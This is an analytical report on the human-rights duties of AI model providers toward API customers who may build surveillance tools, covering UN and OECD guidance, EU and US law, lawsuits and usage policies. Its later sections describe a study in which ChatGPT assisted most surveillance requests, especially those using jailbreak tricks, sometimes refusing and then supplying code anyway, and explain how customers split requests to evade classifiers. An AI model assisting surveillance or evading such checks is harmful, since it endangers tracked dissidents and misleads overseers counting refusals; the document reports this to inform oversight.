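- **Companies that design, build, deploy or operate AI systems** include model providers, and can also include API customers that adapt a model for a particular use. They should keep a register of their AI systems and study the risks of each one.
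- **Users** are companies such as banks and manufacturers that use AI in their ordinary business. They should weigh its risks against the others they face, and may reasonably deal with something more serious first.

For the companies in the middle group, the OECD lists information that may reveal a risk, including the type of user (such as law enforcement and intelligence agencies), the political conditions where the system will run, and any misuse that a company could reasonably foresee. The OECD also suggests that companies screen customers before a sale, where feasible, and stay in contact with resellers afterwards. This advice builds on the OECD's revised general guidelines for multinational companies. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Updated OECD Guidelines reconfirm downstream application of due diligence*, the revised text extends due diligence to organisations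 that license, buy or use a company's products. It also calls for companies to use leverage "prior to and at the point of sale", when a provider can still set conditions.

The UN Working Group's 2025 report covers states and companies that buy AI systems but don't develop any, and mainly concerns systems built for a single task. The Working Group holds these buyers responsible for how they use AI, even if someone else built it. One of its examples is Spain's national football league, which was fined for allegedly installing biometric identification in stadiums without first assessing the effect on data protection. The league replied that it was not responsible for processing the data.

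The provider and the buyer are both responsible, since the Working Group applies the Principles to every stage of an AI system's life. The Working Group also sees buyers as a source of pressure on developers. Many buyers use the same few models, so they could share what they learn about harm and demand changes jointly. A provider might ignore a single hospital's concerns but would probably listen if dozens of hospitals raised them together.

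In June 2026 the UN human rights office published a further report on AI, addressed mainly to states. According to the CADE Project's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, the office wants states to refrain from deploying certain systems, or to ban particular uses, if nobody can effectively reduce the risks. The report's high-risk areas are law enforcement, border management, migration, welfare administration and military applications. This list would also help providers decide which government customers to examine first.

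### Can a provider foresee what customers will do?

A company that sells a general-purpose model can fairly say that it cannot predict every use. Shift cites interviews with businesses and civil society groups in which one of the biggest challenges to emerge was the vast range of possible misuse, some of it far from obvious. Several customers in Anthropic's cases sent requests that looked like ordinary software engineering.

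The Guiding Principles acknowledge that a company with the best policies may still cause or contribute to harm that it did not foresee. But a provider can recognise a familiar kind of risk without predicting exactly what a customer will do. Anthropic and OpenAI have now published enough cases that any provider should expect some customers to build tools for tracking dissidents. Each new report makes it harder for other providers to claim that they could not have foreseen such use.

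Sellers of other general-purpose products have faced the same problem. The manufacturer GE found that some facilities in India were using its portable ultrasound machines to learn the sex of fetuses, so that parents could abort girls. This use was illegal, but the machines also gave people in remote areas access to life-saving treatment. Shift reports that GE trained its sales agents, put warnings on the machines and in every sales contract, and worked with local groups and other companies. Shift does not assess how well these measures worked, and a clinic could easily ignore a warning label. An API provider can go further than a warning and refuse individual requests.

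A harder problem is that, if responsibility grows with knowledge, a provider might reduce its responsibility by storing no data and asking customers no questions. The "should have known" standard is meant to prevent this, but zero data retention also protects hospital patients and journalists' sources. The same 2022 report to the UN Human Rights Council recognises such conflicts and warns that measures to prevent one human rights harm should not create another. A provider could reasonably agree not to store a hospital's requests, but it would be much harder to defend giving a police contractor the same terms without first asking who the contractor works for and what it is building.

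### Can a provider assess millions of customers?

No provider could investigate every account in depth, so a company may start where the risk is greatest, based on factors such as the client's operating conditions or the product involved (Principle 17). If it cannot address all the harm at once, it should begin with the most severe harm, or with harm that delay would make impossible to repair (Principle 24).

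Suppose the letter about the police contractor arrives on the same day as a complaint that a shop's chatbot has quoted the wrong refund terms to 200,000 people. The shop's mistake affects far more people, but under Principle 14 the number affected is only one part of severity, and the shop can pay them back. Nobody can undo the organisers' time in a cell or make the police forget their names. The provider should therefore deal with the contractor first. Severity is relative, so the refund problem might come first on a day when nothing more severe is waiting.

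The OECD suggests completing a short questionnaire for each new AI system, then looking more closely at any that show signs of high risk, to decide which need a full assessment. A provider could adapt this to new accounts. It could also use a model to sort the answers, although the UN Working Group warns that companies using AI for due diligence cannot outsource their responsibility to it.

This answers the objection about numbers, but not the objection that a provider may choose the wrong accounts. A contractor can lie on the questionnaire, and even a truthful answer may go out of date. Prioritising also determines only the order of work. Ruggie still expects the company to address all the harm it is involved in, and a small provider has the same responsibility as a large one, although it may use simpler methods. If a provider has warnings about other accounts but never checks any but its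 fifty largest, it cannot defend this as prioritisation.

### What if the Principles bind no one?

Because no court enforces the Principles as such, companies risk little by endorsing them. The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall* found that 38% of major technology companies publish ethical AI principles, but none disclose the results of their human rights impact assessments. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether an assessment led a company to refuse a customer.

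Some campaigners think the newer guidance has the same weakness. The Manushya Foundation, which works across Southeast Asia, complains that the OECD's guidance on AI uses no stronger word than "consider" for what it asks of companies whose technology may help to put people in prison. OECD Watch, a civil society network, takes a more favourable view in *New OECD due diligence guidance for responsible AI*, partly because the guidance covers steps that many parallel laws and standards leave out.

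Still, a company that ignores the Principles may face legal consequences. Under Principle 23, companies should treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as a matter of legal compliance, because national courts may hear claims about harm abroad and directors can be personally liable. In November 2025, UN News (2025) reported the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights' view that legal obligations increasingly support respect for human rights. The High Commissioner cited courts in Brazil, the United Kingdom, the United States, Thailand and Colombia that had found companies can be held accountable for abuses. But those cases concerned the companies' operations, supply chains or environmental practices, so they are weak evidence that a court would hold a provider liable for what an API customer did.

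Investors have sometimes reacted to how a company's customers use its products. The Norwegian pension company KLP sold its holdings in the heavy machinery maker Caterpillar over concerns about how buyers used its machines, including in the occupied Palestinian territories. In March 2026, three investment organisations filed a proposal asking Alphabet, Google's parent company, to give its board's audit committee formal oversight of AI risks, including risks to human rights. This pressure depends on investors learning of the harm and caring enough to act.

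Due diligence may also help a provider in court by showing that the company took every reasonable step to avoid involvement in an abuse. But Ruggie warns that companies should not expect it to protect them from liability automatically. In the police example, a careful written assessment would help the provider little if it had left the lawyers' letter unanswered.

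## Does any law require providers to check how customers use their models?

Neither the European Union nor the United States has a general law that requires providers to find out what their API customers do with a model. Export controls and sanctions forbid some sales, and EU law requires the makers of the most capable models to assess large-scale risks from the models' use. But the EU's due diligence law largely does not cover the customers of a service, and in June 2026 the US Supreme Court ended the main way foreign victims of abuse had tried to sue American suppliers.

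### The EU's due diligence directive

The Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, adopted in 2024, turns parts of the UN Guiding Principles into binding law. Large companies must look for harm to human rights and the environment in their business, and prevent or end it. The directive originally covered EU companies with 1,000 employees and a turnover of €450 million, but in February 2026 the EU cut it back through a package of amendments called Omnibus I. According to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive*, it now broadly covers EU companies with 5,000 employees and a turnover of €1.5 billion, and non-EU companies with that turnover inside the EU. Non-EU companies have no employee threshold, so an American provider with a small staff could still be covered. Microsoft, Google and Amazon are far above the turnover threshold.

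None of them has duties under the directive yet. The Belgian law firm Eubelius reports that member states have until 26 July 2028 to write it into national law and that companies must comply from 26 July 2029. Fines cannot exceed 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, according to CDX's *EU Council Adopts Final Omnibus I Package* (2026). The amendments also removed an EU-wide rule on compensation, so victims must rely on each country's liability law.

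Even in 2029, the directive will probably not require a provider to examine its API customers. It covers a company's own operations, its subsidiaries and its "chain of activities", defined in Article 3. The chain includes every upstream business partner whose work goes into the product or service, but the only downstream partners it includes are those that distribute, transport or store a product on the company's behalf. A police force that buys a manufacturer's cameras is therefore not part of the chain, though a warehouse that stores them for the manufacturer is. For services, which include API access, the directive's preamble excludes all downstream partners. A provider would have to check how its contractors treat the people who label its training data, but not whether a police contractor uses the model to find protesters. A cloud platform that resells the model would probably fall outside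 the chain too.

The voluntary UN and OECD standards do cover customers. *Downstream due diligence* (2023), a briefing paper published while the EU was negotiating the directive, accuses some participants of trying to take the discussion back a decade by denying this. EU legislators still gave the directive a narrower scope than those standards.

The directive might still cover some customer use, because it applies to a company's own operations and a model generates its replies on the provider's servers. If Claude writes surveillance software for a customer, a regulator could treat that work as part of Anthropic's operations. But almost every online service runs on the seller's computers, so this reading would undo most of the exclusion that legislators wrote for services.

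### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, also from 2024, assigns duties according to a company's role. Article 53 applies to anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including through an API or from abroad. The provider must document the model, give technical information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The documentation must include the provider's usage policy, but the article does not require the provider to check that customers follow it.

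Article 55 of the EU AI Act places further duties on providers of models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These providers must assess and reduce systemic risks in the EU, including those that stem from the use of the model, and must report serious incidents. The definition of systemic risk includes harm to fundamental rights that can spread at scale. These duties are the closest EU law comes to requiring providers to watch for misuse. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers that neglect them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But Article 55 concerns Europe-wide risks, and a police contractor's use of a model in a single tool would seldom reach that level.

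Most of the duties about particular uses fall on other companies. Take the tool that ranks job applicants. Recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so the software firm that builds the tool must manage its risks, test it and document it. The employer is the "deployer", which must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and keep logs for at least six months. A public authority would also have to assess the effect on fundamental rights before it started. The company that runs the underlying model owes the software firm good documentation, but it does not have to find out which applicants the employer turns away. (These high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay those for uses such as recruitment until as late as December 2027.)

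Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned selling or using an AI system in the EU to predict crimes from a person's profile alone, to build face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting photos from the internet, or to infer political opinions from biometric data such as faces. Fines can reach 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million. The rule on biometric data would not have covered S2T's platform, which sorted people by political leaning based on their posts. Article 5's separate ban on social scoring might cover such a tool if officials used its ratings to treat people unjustifiably badly. In its non-binding guidelines on these bans, the Commission expects sellers of general-purpose systems to build in safeguards against foreseeable prohibited uses and to exclude those uses in their contracts.

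The Act does not apply to systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates them. It still covers ordinary police work and general-purpose models that a provider sells to everyone, even if an army is one of the buyers. The exemption applies to what the army or intelligence service builds with the model. The Act's rules on systems also apply only if there is some connection with the EU, such as a sale there or use of the output there. Lakana 360, which an intelligence service runs in Mali, would be excluded on both grounds.

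Data protection law could matter more for customers abroad, because it can apply to personal data that a company handles through a European establishment, wherever the people concerned live. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) is testing this in a complaint against Microsoft, whose services an Israeli military unit used to store intercepted Palestinian calls. Law Society of Ireland's *ICCL files Gaza complaint against Microsoft* reports the group's allegation that Microsoft's own processing enabled the interception and storage of calls "at a mass scale". Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company that processes data for a customer must tell the customer if it believes an instruction is unlawful, which is less than a duty to investigate. But if the Irish regulator upheld the complaint, any provider that stored requests in the EU would have a strong reason to ask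 what its government customers were storing.

### Cisco and the people its equipment allegedly helped to persecute

In 2011, members of Falun Gong sued Cisco, the American networking equipment maker, alleging that it had knowingly developed technology that the Chinese government used to track and persecute them. Their main claim relied on the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners sue in US federal courts over certain violations of international law. One plaintiff also sued two Cisco executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991. An appeals court revived the case in 2023, according to Reuters' *U.S. Supreme Court ends suit alleging Cisco helped China pursue Falun Gong* (2026).

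The Supreme Court ended it on 23 June 2026 by six votes to three. The Court held that courts may not create new kinds of claim under the Alien Tort Statute, and that the torture act does not make anyone liable for aiding and abetting (Mayer Brown, *Supreme Court Bars Creation of New Causes of Action*, 2026). The first holding reaches well beyond suppliers, because it removes the room the Court had left in 2004 for a few new claims based on international law (White & Case, *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability*).

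No trial tested the allegations against Cisco, but they were much stronger than anything known about a model provider, because the plaintiffs said Cisco knew what it was building and for whom. If such allegations are not enough for a federal human rights claim, a Tibetan exile has almost no prospect of bringing one against Anthropic over a dossier that Claude wrote about the exile at a Chinese official's request.

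The majority suggested that "the political branches or other international actors may well provide redress". An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations is scathing about this, and argues that the ruling rules out any effective examination of the claims under federal law. That seems right as far as victims' own lawsuits are concerned. The government can still prosecute a company that breaks export controls or sanctions, and Congress could pass a new statute. Victims can also try ordinary negligence claims under state law, though they would have to persuade an American court to hear a dispute about events abroad. (WhatsApp's successful suit against the spyware maker NSO is little help to them, because WhatsApp sued over intrusions into its own service.)

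Suppliers were already hard to sue for aiding a customer's crimes. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under an antiterrorism law because the group had used their platforms. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. The companies had offered the group the same service as everyone else, and the Court found no general duty to cut off customers after discovering that they were using a service for illegal ends. A provider that sells standard API access could make the same argument, but the argument would be much less convincing from a provider that had sent engineers to improve a police force's protest tool.

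### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

A different set of American cases concerns what a provider owes to strangers once it has noticed a dangerous user. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old, Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then six people at a school, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account before the attack because of what she wrote, and she had opened another. OpenAI said it had considered alerting the police about her but had not, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026).

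That first suit came in March. The number of claims has since grown to 37, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* (Moon, 2026) reports that the province sued in September. The shooter was an ordinary ChatGPT user, but a provider that bans an API customer for tracking dissidents also has to decide whether to warn anyone.

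OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quotes OpenAI's view that the province's interest "far outweighs" California's. On 7 December, OpenAI added that it had no legal duty to tell the police. American law usually doesn't require people to protect strangers from a third person. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff* (1976), in which California's highest court held that a psychotherapist must take reasonable steps to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, quotes OpenAI's claim that it has no such "special duty".

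OpenAI has a point, since it was not treating the shooter, and a psychotherapist's duty depends on a threat to someone identifiable. The plaintiffs can reply that the company knew enough to ban her and to discuss calling the police. OpenAI also told the court that ChatGPT had turned down her requests over 1,800 times and had advised her on more than 500 occasions to seek professional help. OpenAI presents these figures as evidence that its safeguards worked, but each refusal also means that the system had detected something wrong.

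In June, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for failing to warn users that ChatGPT could be dangerous, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told reporters that cases like Tumbler Ridge show the risk of letting AI companies regulate themselves when the law could require them to report violent threats. Such a law might have helped in Tumbler Ridge, but it would not help the people in the Iranian units' files, because the security forces were the customer in that case.

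### Does looking create liability?

The strongest evidence against OpenAI comes from its own monitoring. If nobody had reviewed the shooter's conversations, the plaintiffs would find it much harder to argue that the company knew about the danger, so a cautious lawyer might conclude that providers should monitor less.

Early internet services could increase their liability by reviewing what they carried. In 1991 a New York court found that the online service CompuServe, which did not review its content, was not liable for a defamatory publication. Four years later another New York court treated a competitor, Prodigy, as the publisher of a user's post, largely because Prodigy screened its message boards. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects services that remove objectionable material in good faith. It is unsettled whether the section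 covers text that a model writes, and it was not designed for cases where a company sees a threat and does not report it to anyone.

American law requires an online service that learns of child sexual abuse material to report it, but does not require the service to search for it. A similar rule for model providers would give them a clear duty to act on what they found, but those that preferred not to know could still choose not to check how customers use their models.

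Failing to monitor customers also carries legal risk. Negligence often depends on what a company should have known, and courts can treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. *Taamneh* suggests that knowing about a customer's misconduct does not by itself make a supplier an accomplice. The legal risk is probably greatest for a company that investigates, records its concerns and then does nothing, like the provider that left the lawyers' letter about the police contractor unanswered. Monitoring is a smaller legal risk than it first appears for a provider willing to act on what it finds.

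So far, the large providers do not seem to have reduced their monitoring. Anthropic began requiring 30 days of data storage for its most capable models three months after the first Tumbler Ridge suit, and OpenAI kept publishing reports about accounts it had banned. However, both have security reasons to monitor traffic, and a smaller provider may not. The lawsuits could also affect who receives the warnings. Under Anthropic's September alternative, warnings go to the customer, so the company may never learn what its software has detected. Legislators could reduce the problem by protecting providers that investigate in good faith and penalising those that ignore credible evidence. The EU's Digital Services Act already does the first for companies that host users' content, which do not lose their legal protection merely because they search it voluntarily.

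### Complaints to OECD contact points

Complaints to the OECD's National Contact Points can concern what a company's customers do, but they may achieve little. In 2013, Privacy International, a British campaign group, and its partners complained that Gamma International, a British seller of spyware, had supplied surveillance products to Bahrain, where the authorities arrested and tortured dissidents. The British contact point could not verify the sale. Privacy International's *OECD Complaint v. Gamma (Surveillance Technology Exports from UK to Bahrain)* reports that in December 2014 the contact point still found Gamma's conduct inconsistent with several paragraphs on human rights and due diligence in the OECD's guidelines. It made four recommendations, including that Gamma cooperate with official remedy processes for victims.

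Gamma ignored the recommendations and did not answer a letter asking for an update. The UK National Contact Point's *Follow up statement after recommendations in complaint from Privacy International* (2016) concludes that the company had made "no progress (or effort)". The contact point could not impose a penalty, so it recorded its regret and warned that Gamma could expect more complaints.

According to Privacy International's *OECD complaint filed by human rights groups against British surveillance company*, Gamma had claimed that it could not practically sell a system with a remote off switch because no customer would buy one. This defence would not work for a model provider, because every API customer buys access that the provider can switch off remotely.

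The overall figures are a little more encouraging. OECD's *National Contact Points for Responsible Business Conduct* (2026) counts 120 new complaints in 2025, more than double the previous record, of which 13 concerned the information and communication sector. The contact points closed 56 cases that year, 30 of which they had accepted. Seven of the 30 ended in an agreement. In seven others, the contact point formally decided whether the company had followed the guidelines, and each time it found that the company had not. The average concluded case took about 29 months, which is too slow for a person whom police have detained with the help of a model. The provider may also have replaced the model twice in that time.

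Contact points planned to follow up on 16 cases concluded in 2024, but reported on only six follow-ups in 2025. The company had carried out all the recommendations in two of those six cases and none in another two.

In 2021 a Dutch research centre complained, on behalf of 474 organisations in Myanmar, about the Norwegian telecoms company Telenor's decision to sell its business there to a Lebanese investment company. Mediation led to a memorandum of understanding and then stalled. In December 2025 the Norwegian contact point found that Telenor's due diligence had been insufficient, and recommended that the company help fund digital security support for people in Myanmar whose data had put them at risk. Telenor can refuse, but it would have to do so in public. Nobody seems to have brought such a complaint against a model provider over its customers yet.

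### Shareholder proposals

Shareholders have asked the large cloud companies about customer due diligence. Votes on these requests are usually advisory in the United States, so a board may disregard even a majority, but it is awkward for a board to ignore a large minority of investors.

Microsoft's shareholders voted in December 2025 on a proposal for a report on how well the company prevents, identifies and addresses customers' misuse of its AI and cloud products. The proposal won 26.34% of the vote, according to PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*. The news site GeekWire reported that Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises large investors on how to vote, had taken the rare step of backing it. A separate proposal about data centres in Saudi Arabia and similar countries won more than 27%.

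Shareholders are due to vote again on the due diligence proposal on 8 December 2026. This time its filers hold more than $300 million in shares, up from $80 million. Investor Advocates for Social Justice presents their case in *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026). It points out that Microsoft's first review of the Israeli military's use of its technology missed the misuse, and that a second review found it only after journalists had. It also complains that the summary Microsoft published in June 2026 gives no methodology and does not mention remedy. The group is campaigning for votes, but the order of events supports its main point that Microsoft's own checks did not uncover the problem.

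Proposals at Amazon have won less support. One was for a report on customer due diligence and mentioned government customers with poor human rights records. It won 16.79% of the vote (PRI, *Report on Customer Due Diligence at AMAZON.COM, INC*). Another, for an independent assessment of how the board oversees AI's risks to human rights, won 10.27% (PRI, *Human Rights Impact of AI Deployment at AMAZON.COM, INC*).

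Shareholders other than the founders have little influence on the result at Alphabet. Larry Page and Sergey Brin held 51.3% of the votes when the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reported on an earlier round of proposals, all of which failed. A low overall percentage can therefore hide strong support among other shareholders. At Palantir, the data analysis company, 56% of the shareholders who were not insiders supported a human rights impact assessment, according to the investors' statement on Microsoft.

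Even shareholder proposals, a mild form of pressure, are getting harder to use. In 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, stopped reviewing most companies' requests to leave proposals off the ballot. Manifest's *Amazon Shareholder Proposals* found that Amazon was set to exclude at least seven, on subjects including AI and human rights. The SEC now plans to give up federal oversight of shareholder proposals. Microsoft has agreed to keep accepting them through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*).

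### The instruments compared

| Instrument | Who is bound | Is customer use covered? | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU due diligence directive, from July 2029 | EU companies with 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover; others with €1.5 billion turnover in the EU | Generally not, when the company sells a service | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers that offer models in the EU | Only systemic risks, and only for the most capable models | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
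| AI Act, high-risk systems | Mainly the companies that build and deploy the systems | Yes, but the model provider need not check it | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| AI Act, banned practices | Anyone who sells or uses such a system in the EU | Yes, for the listed practices, except in military and national security systems | Up to 7% of turnover or €35 million |
| EU data protection law | Companies that handle personal data within its scope | Possibly, through the provider's own processing | Up to 4% of turnover or €20 million |
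| Alien Tort Statute and Torture Victim Protection Act | Suppliers no longer face aiding-and-abetting claims | No, since *Cisco v. Doe* | None for aiding a customer |
| US negligence law | Companies that owe the victim a duty of care | Undecided; the Tumbler Ridge suits may clarify it | Damages |
| OECD guidelines | Nobody legally; they address multinationals operating in or from 52 countries | Yes | Published findings and recommendations |
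| Shareholder proposals | Nobody, as a rule; the votes are advisory | If the proposal asks about it | An embarrassing vote |

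## What do providers' usage policies forbid, and how are they enforced?

Because there is so little law on the subject, the main limits on API customers come from their contracts with providers. These limits are strict on paper. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* forbids almost everything that the customers described in the company's September threat report did. The current version took effect on 12 November 2026, according to the tracking site ConductAtlas. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid much of the same conduct. Enforcing these policies is harder, because a provider can act only on the violations it notices.

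### What the policies forbid

Anthropic bans tracking people's location, movements, communications or associations without their consent, even if the customer only analyses data collected earlier. It also bans building or improving tools for this kind of surveillance. The rule on tools matters in cases like Lakana 360, the Malian interception platform, where Claude helped only with the software engineering.

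Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is much shorter. Its one line on surveillance bans generating or distributing content that tracks or monitors people without their consent. This wording applies more clearly to a report about one person than to the code for a tool that will produce thousands of reports.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Bans monitoring people's private information without authorisation | Bans tracking people without consent, and building tools for it | Bans content that tracks or monitors people without consent |
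| Profiling | Bans classifying people by behaviour or traits, and inferring sensitive attributes | Bans dossiers meant to harass, surveil or harm someone | No separate rule, but bans violating privacy rights |
| Biometric identification | Bans face databases without consent and real-time identification in public places | Bans facial recognition for tracking people without consent | Bans using biometrics without consent where the law requires it |
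| Predictive policing | Bans predicting crime solely from traits or profiling | Bans it entirely, along with suggesting whom to investigate or arrest | No separate rule |
| Repression of speech | No separate rule on censorship, but bans interfering with human rights | Bans finding content for a government to censor | No separate rule |
| Military use | Bans weapons work; other national security uses need approval | Bans weapons work, targeting and battlefield management | No separate rule, but bans facilitating violence |
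| Are human rights named? | Yes | Yes, in a rule on law enforcement | No |
| Exceptions | Case by case, for approved partners | Tailored contracts for some government customers | For education, science or art, or where public benefit outweighs harm |

Small differences in wording can decide whether a tool breaks the rules. OpenAI's ban on crime prediction closely follows Article 5 of the EU AI Act, including the word "solely", so a police force might escape it by adding arrest records to the profile. Google's rule on biometrics depends on whether the law requires consent, and a repressive government can pass a law that doesn't require it. The policies' references to human rights could fill some of these gaps, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic explains how it would decide whether a use impairs those rights.

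Both companies also allow some decisions that seriously affect people, provided that a human reviews them. Under Anthropic's rules, a customer may use Claude to rank job applicants or recommend the outcome of an asylum claim if a qualified person reviews each recommendation and the applicant knows that AI was involved. The policy does not exclude whole industries, so knowing who a customer is isn't enough to tell whether it is breaking the rules. A spyware company, for example, could use Claude for its payroll without violating any of them.

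*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) compared the terms for various AI tools and found that their usage restrictions differ substantially in how specific they are. The policies of Microsoft and Amazon, which sell both their own models and other companies', show this range. In 2024 Microsoft barred customers of its Azure OpenAI service from using it for facial recognition by or for US police departments. This rule is precise but covers only one technology in one country. Amazon's responsible AI policy has ruled out "unlawful" tracking, monitoring and identification, which offers little protection where the government doing the tracking also writes the law. Amazon has also barred the use of AI to perform a lethal function without human authorisation or control, a far looser limit on weapons than Anthropic's.

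Chinese providers face legal requirements that can work against human rights. China's 2023 rules on generative AI services for the public require providers to keep out content that incites subversion of state power. A provider that finds a user doing something illegal must take measures such as warning or suspending the user, keep records, and report the user to the authorities. American providers take much the same steps against surveillance customers, but in China these steps can expose a dissident to the police.

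### Approvals and exceptions

OpenAI used to review applications before they reached the public. According to its changelog, it stopped requiring this approval in October 2022, and on 9 November, three weeks before releasing ChatGPT, it replaced mandatory registration of applications with monitoring.

The November 2026 policy again requires approval for customers that use OpenAI's models for national security, law enforcement or intelligence purposes, and for platforms that give third parties direct access to the models. An ordinary app that uses a model does not need approval.

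Under this rule, OpenAI could close the police contractor's account in the earlier example because the contractor had served the police without approval. It would not first have to establish that officers had detained anyone unlawfully. The rule still works only if the contractor applies for approval or OpenAI notices that it hasn't.

When OpenAI grants an exception, it considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments. Approved government customers still may not use its tools for mass domestic surveillance, but people in other countries don't have the same express protection. Anthropic can adapt its restrictions to a government customer's "public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the safeguards adequate. Its dispute with the Pentagon concerned terms of this kind. Neither policy commits the company to publishing its exceptions, so readers of the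 public rules cannot tell which ones apply to a particular agency.

Most customers have users of their own, and providers differ in how they extend their rules to those users. Anthropic's policy applies to resellers' customers and to the end users of any product that contains Claude, although many of these people have no agreement with Anthropic. In practice, Anthropic can act only against the account that sends the requests. Google's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, which covers the most capable models from other companies on its cloud, goes further by requiring resellers to impose equivalent obligations on certain customers and to give Google rights it can enforce directly against those customers.

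### The steps of enforcement

| Step | What it can draw on | With zero data retention | When a reseller holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's refusal | The current conversation | No change | No change |
| Automated classifiers | Usually one exchange or session | They still run, but the provider may keep only the results | The reseller, the provider or both may run them |
| Search for patterns in stored requests | Weeks of traffic, sometimes across accounts | Needs a special arrangement, such as storage in the customer's own cloud | Depends on the terms between the companies |
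| Human investigation | Flagged exchanges, account details, public sources | Little to read beyond flagged exchanges | Each company may hold part of the evidence |
| Warning, suspension or ban | The account | No change | The provider may need the reseller to act |
| Appeal | The customer's explanation and any stored evidence | Fewer records to check the explanation against | May have to go through the reseller |

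A refusal has little consequence for the customer, who can rephrase the request and try again. Under Anthropic's policy, a block does not by itself indicate a violation, which is reasonable because novelists and security researchers run into blocks too.

Some automated classifiers are tools that customers can use to police their own users. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a study of ways to govern models while they are in use, describes a free moderation service from OpenAI, paid and configurable "guardrails" from Amazon, and adjustable filters from Google for hate speech, harassment, dangerous content and sexual content. None of Google's four adjustable categories is surveillance. A customer that is itself the abuser can also leave these tools off, so the classifiers that matter for due diligence are the ones providers run themselves.

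If a classifier flags something, a person may review it. On Google's cloud, authorised employees can read flagged prompts, and Google may ask the customer to explain them. If the customer does not fix the problem, or the abuse is severe or repeated, Google can suspend or end access. Asking for an explanation is fair to honest customers, but it also gives a dishonest customer time to copy its code and open another account. Anthropic's policy lists warnings, slower service, limits, suspension and termination in no fixed order, so the company can take any of the other measures without first giving a warning.

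OpenAI lets customers appeal if they think it has made a mistake. People whom a customer has tracked have no equivalent process. They can report misuse, but neither company's policy commits it to replying or to telling them what happened to the account.

### How often does ChatGPT refuse?

*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain and Vincent, 2026) is the most direct outside test of refusals. Hussain and Vincent wrote 110 surveillance requests in seven categories, such as planning camera networks, profiling individuals and writing monitoring software. Half were plain, and half used known tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. The researchers entered each request in a fresh session on the public ChatGPT website without logging in, and one of them read every reply to judge whether it gave substantive help.

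ChatGPT helped with 33 of the 55 plain requests (60%). When the researchers repeated the other 22 with a short standard text in front, it helped with eight more. It helped with 40 of the 55 requests that used tricks from the start, and 35 of those 40 replies neither mentioned a legal or ethical concern nor suggested an alternative that protected privacy.

ChatGPT helped with 8 of 18 requests about disinformation and censorship, but with 12 of 15 about surveillance infrastructure. A likely explanation is that "disinformation" already sounds harmful, whereas a design for 500 camera feeds sounds like an engineering problem. ChatGPT helped most often, in 11 of 12 cases, when a request combined several methods, such as facial recognition with social scoring. Ideally it would help least with these requests, because a combined system is usually more dangerous than its parts.

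The study also found four replies in which ChatGPT refused the request and then supplied code for a narrower version of it. Two standard automated graders scored these replies as largely harmless. A provider that used such graders to count refusals would overstate how much its model withholds.

The researchers developed the requests by trial and error against ChatGPT, and they note that the percentages describe this set of requests, not the model. The percentages therefore don't measure how often ChatGPT helps real surveillance customers. OpenAI's website did not disclose which model version was answering, and the study did not test whether the replies gave anyone more than a web search would. The researchers deliberately avoided the API, where the filters may differ, so an API customer might get more refusals or fewer. The final tests, in May 2026, predate OpenAI's current policy. Still,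 the study is good evidence that refusals alone do not enforce a ban on surveillance.

### Why split-up work is hard to recognise

To find protest organisers, the police contractor's tool needs a program that collects public posts, a database that links accounts belonging to the same person, a model that sorts posts by topic, and a web page that shows a ranked list. A shoe company needs the same four things to find out which customers are complaining about its new trainers. If the contractor asks for one component at a time and calls the people in the database "users", no single request contains the information that would justify a refusal.

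The problem is worse because such customers are rare. Suppose 20 of a provider's million accounts are building surveillance tools, and a classifier catches 18 of them but wrongly flags only 0.5% of the rest, or about 5,000 accounts. Investigators would have to examine roughly 280 accounts for each real case they found. At an hour per account, reviewing every flagged account would take one person about two and a half years. The provider could make the classifier less sensitive, but it would then miss more of the 20.

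Reviewing requests together helps because each may contain only a small clue. The contractor may paste in an error message that includes the name of a police server, or ask for a column called "warrant number". Coding agents can provide more context than a chatbot because they often read a project's other files before changing one. But the contractor can divide the work between two providers, or use an open-weight model for the most revealing part, so that no provider has all the clues.

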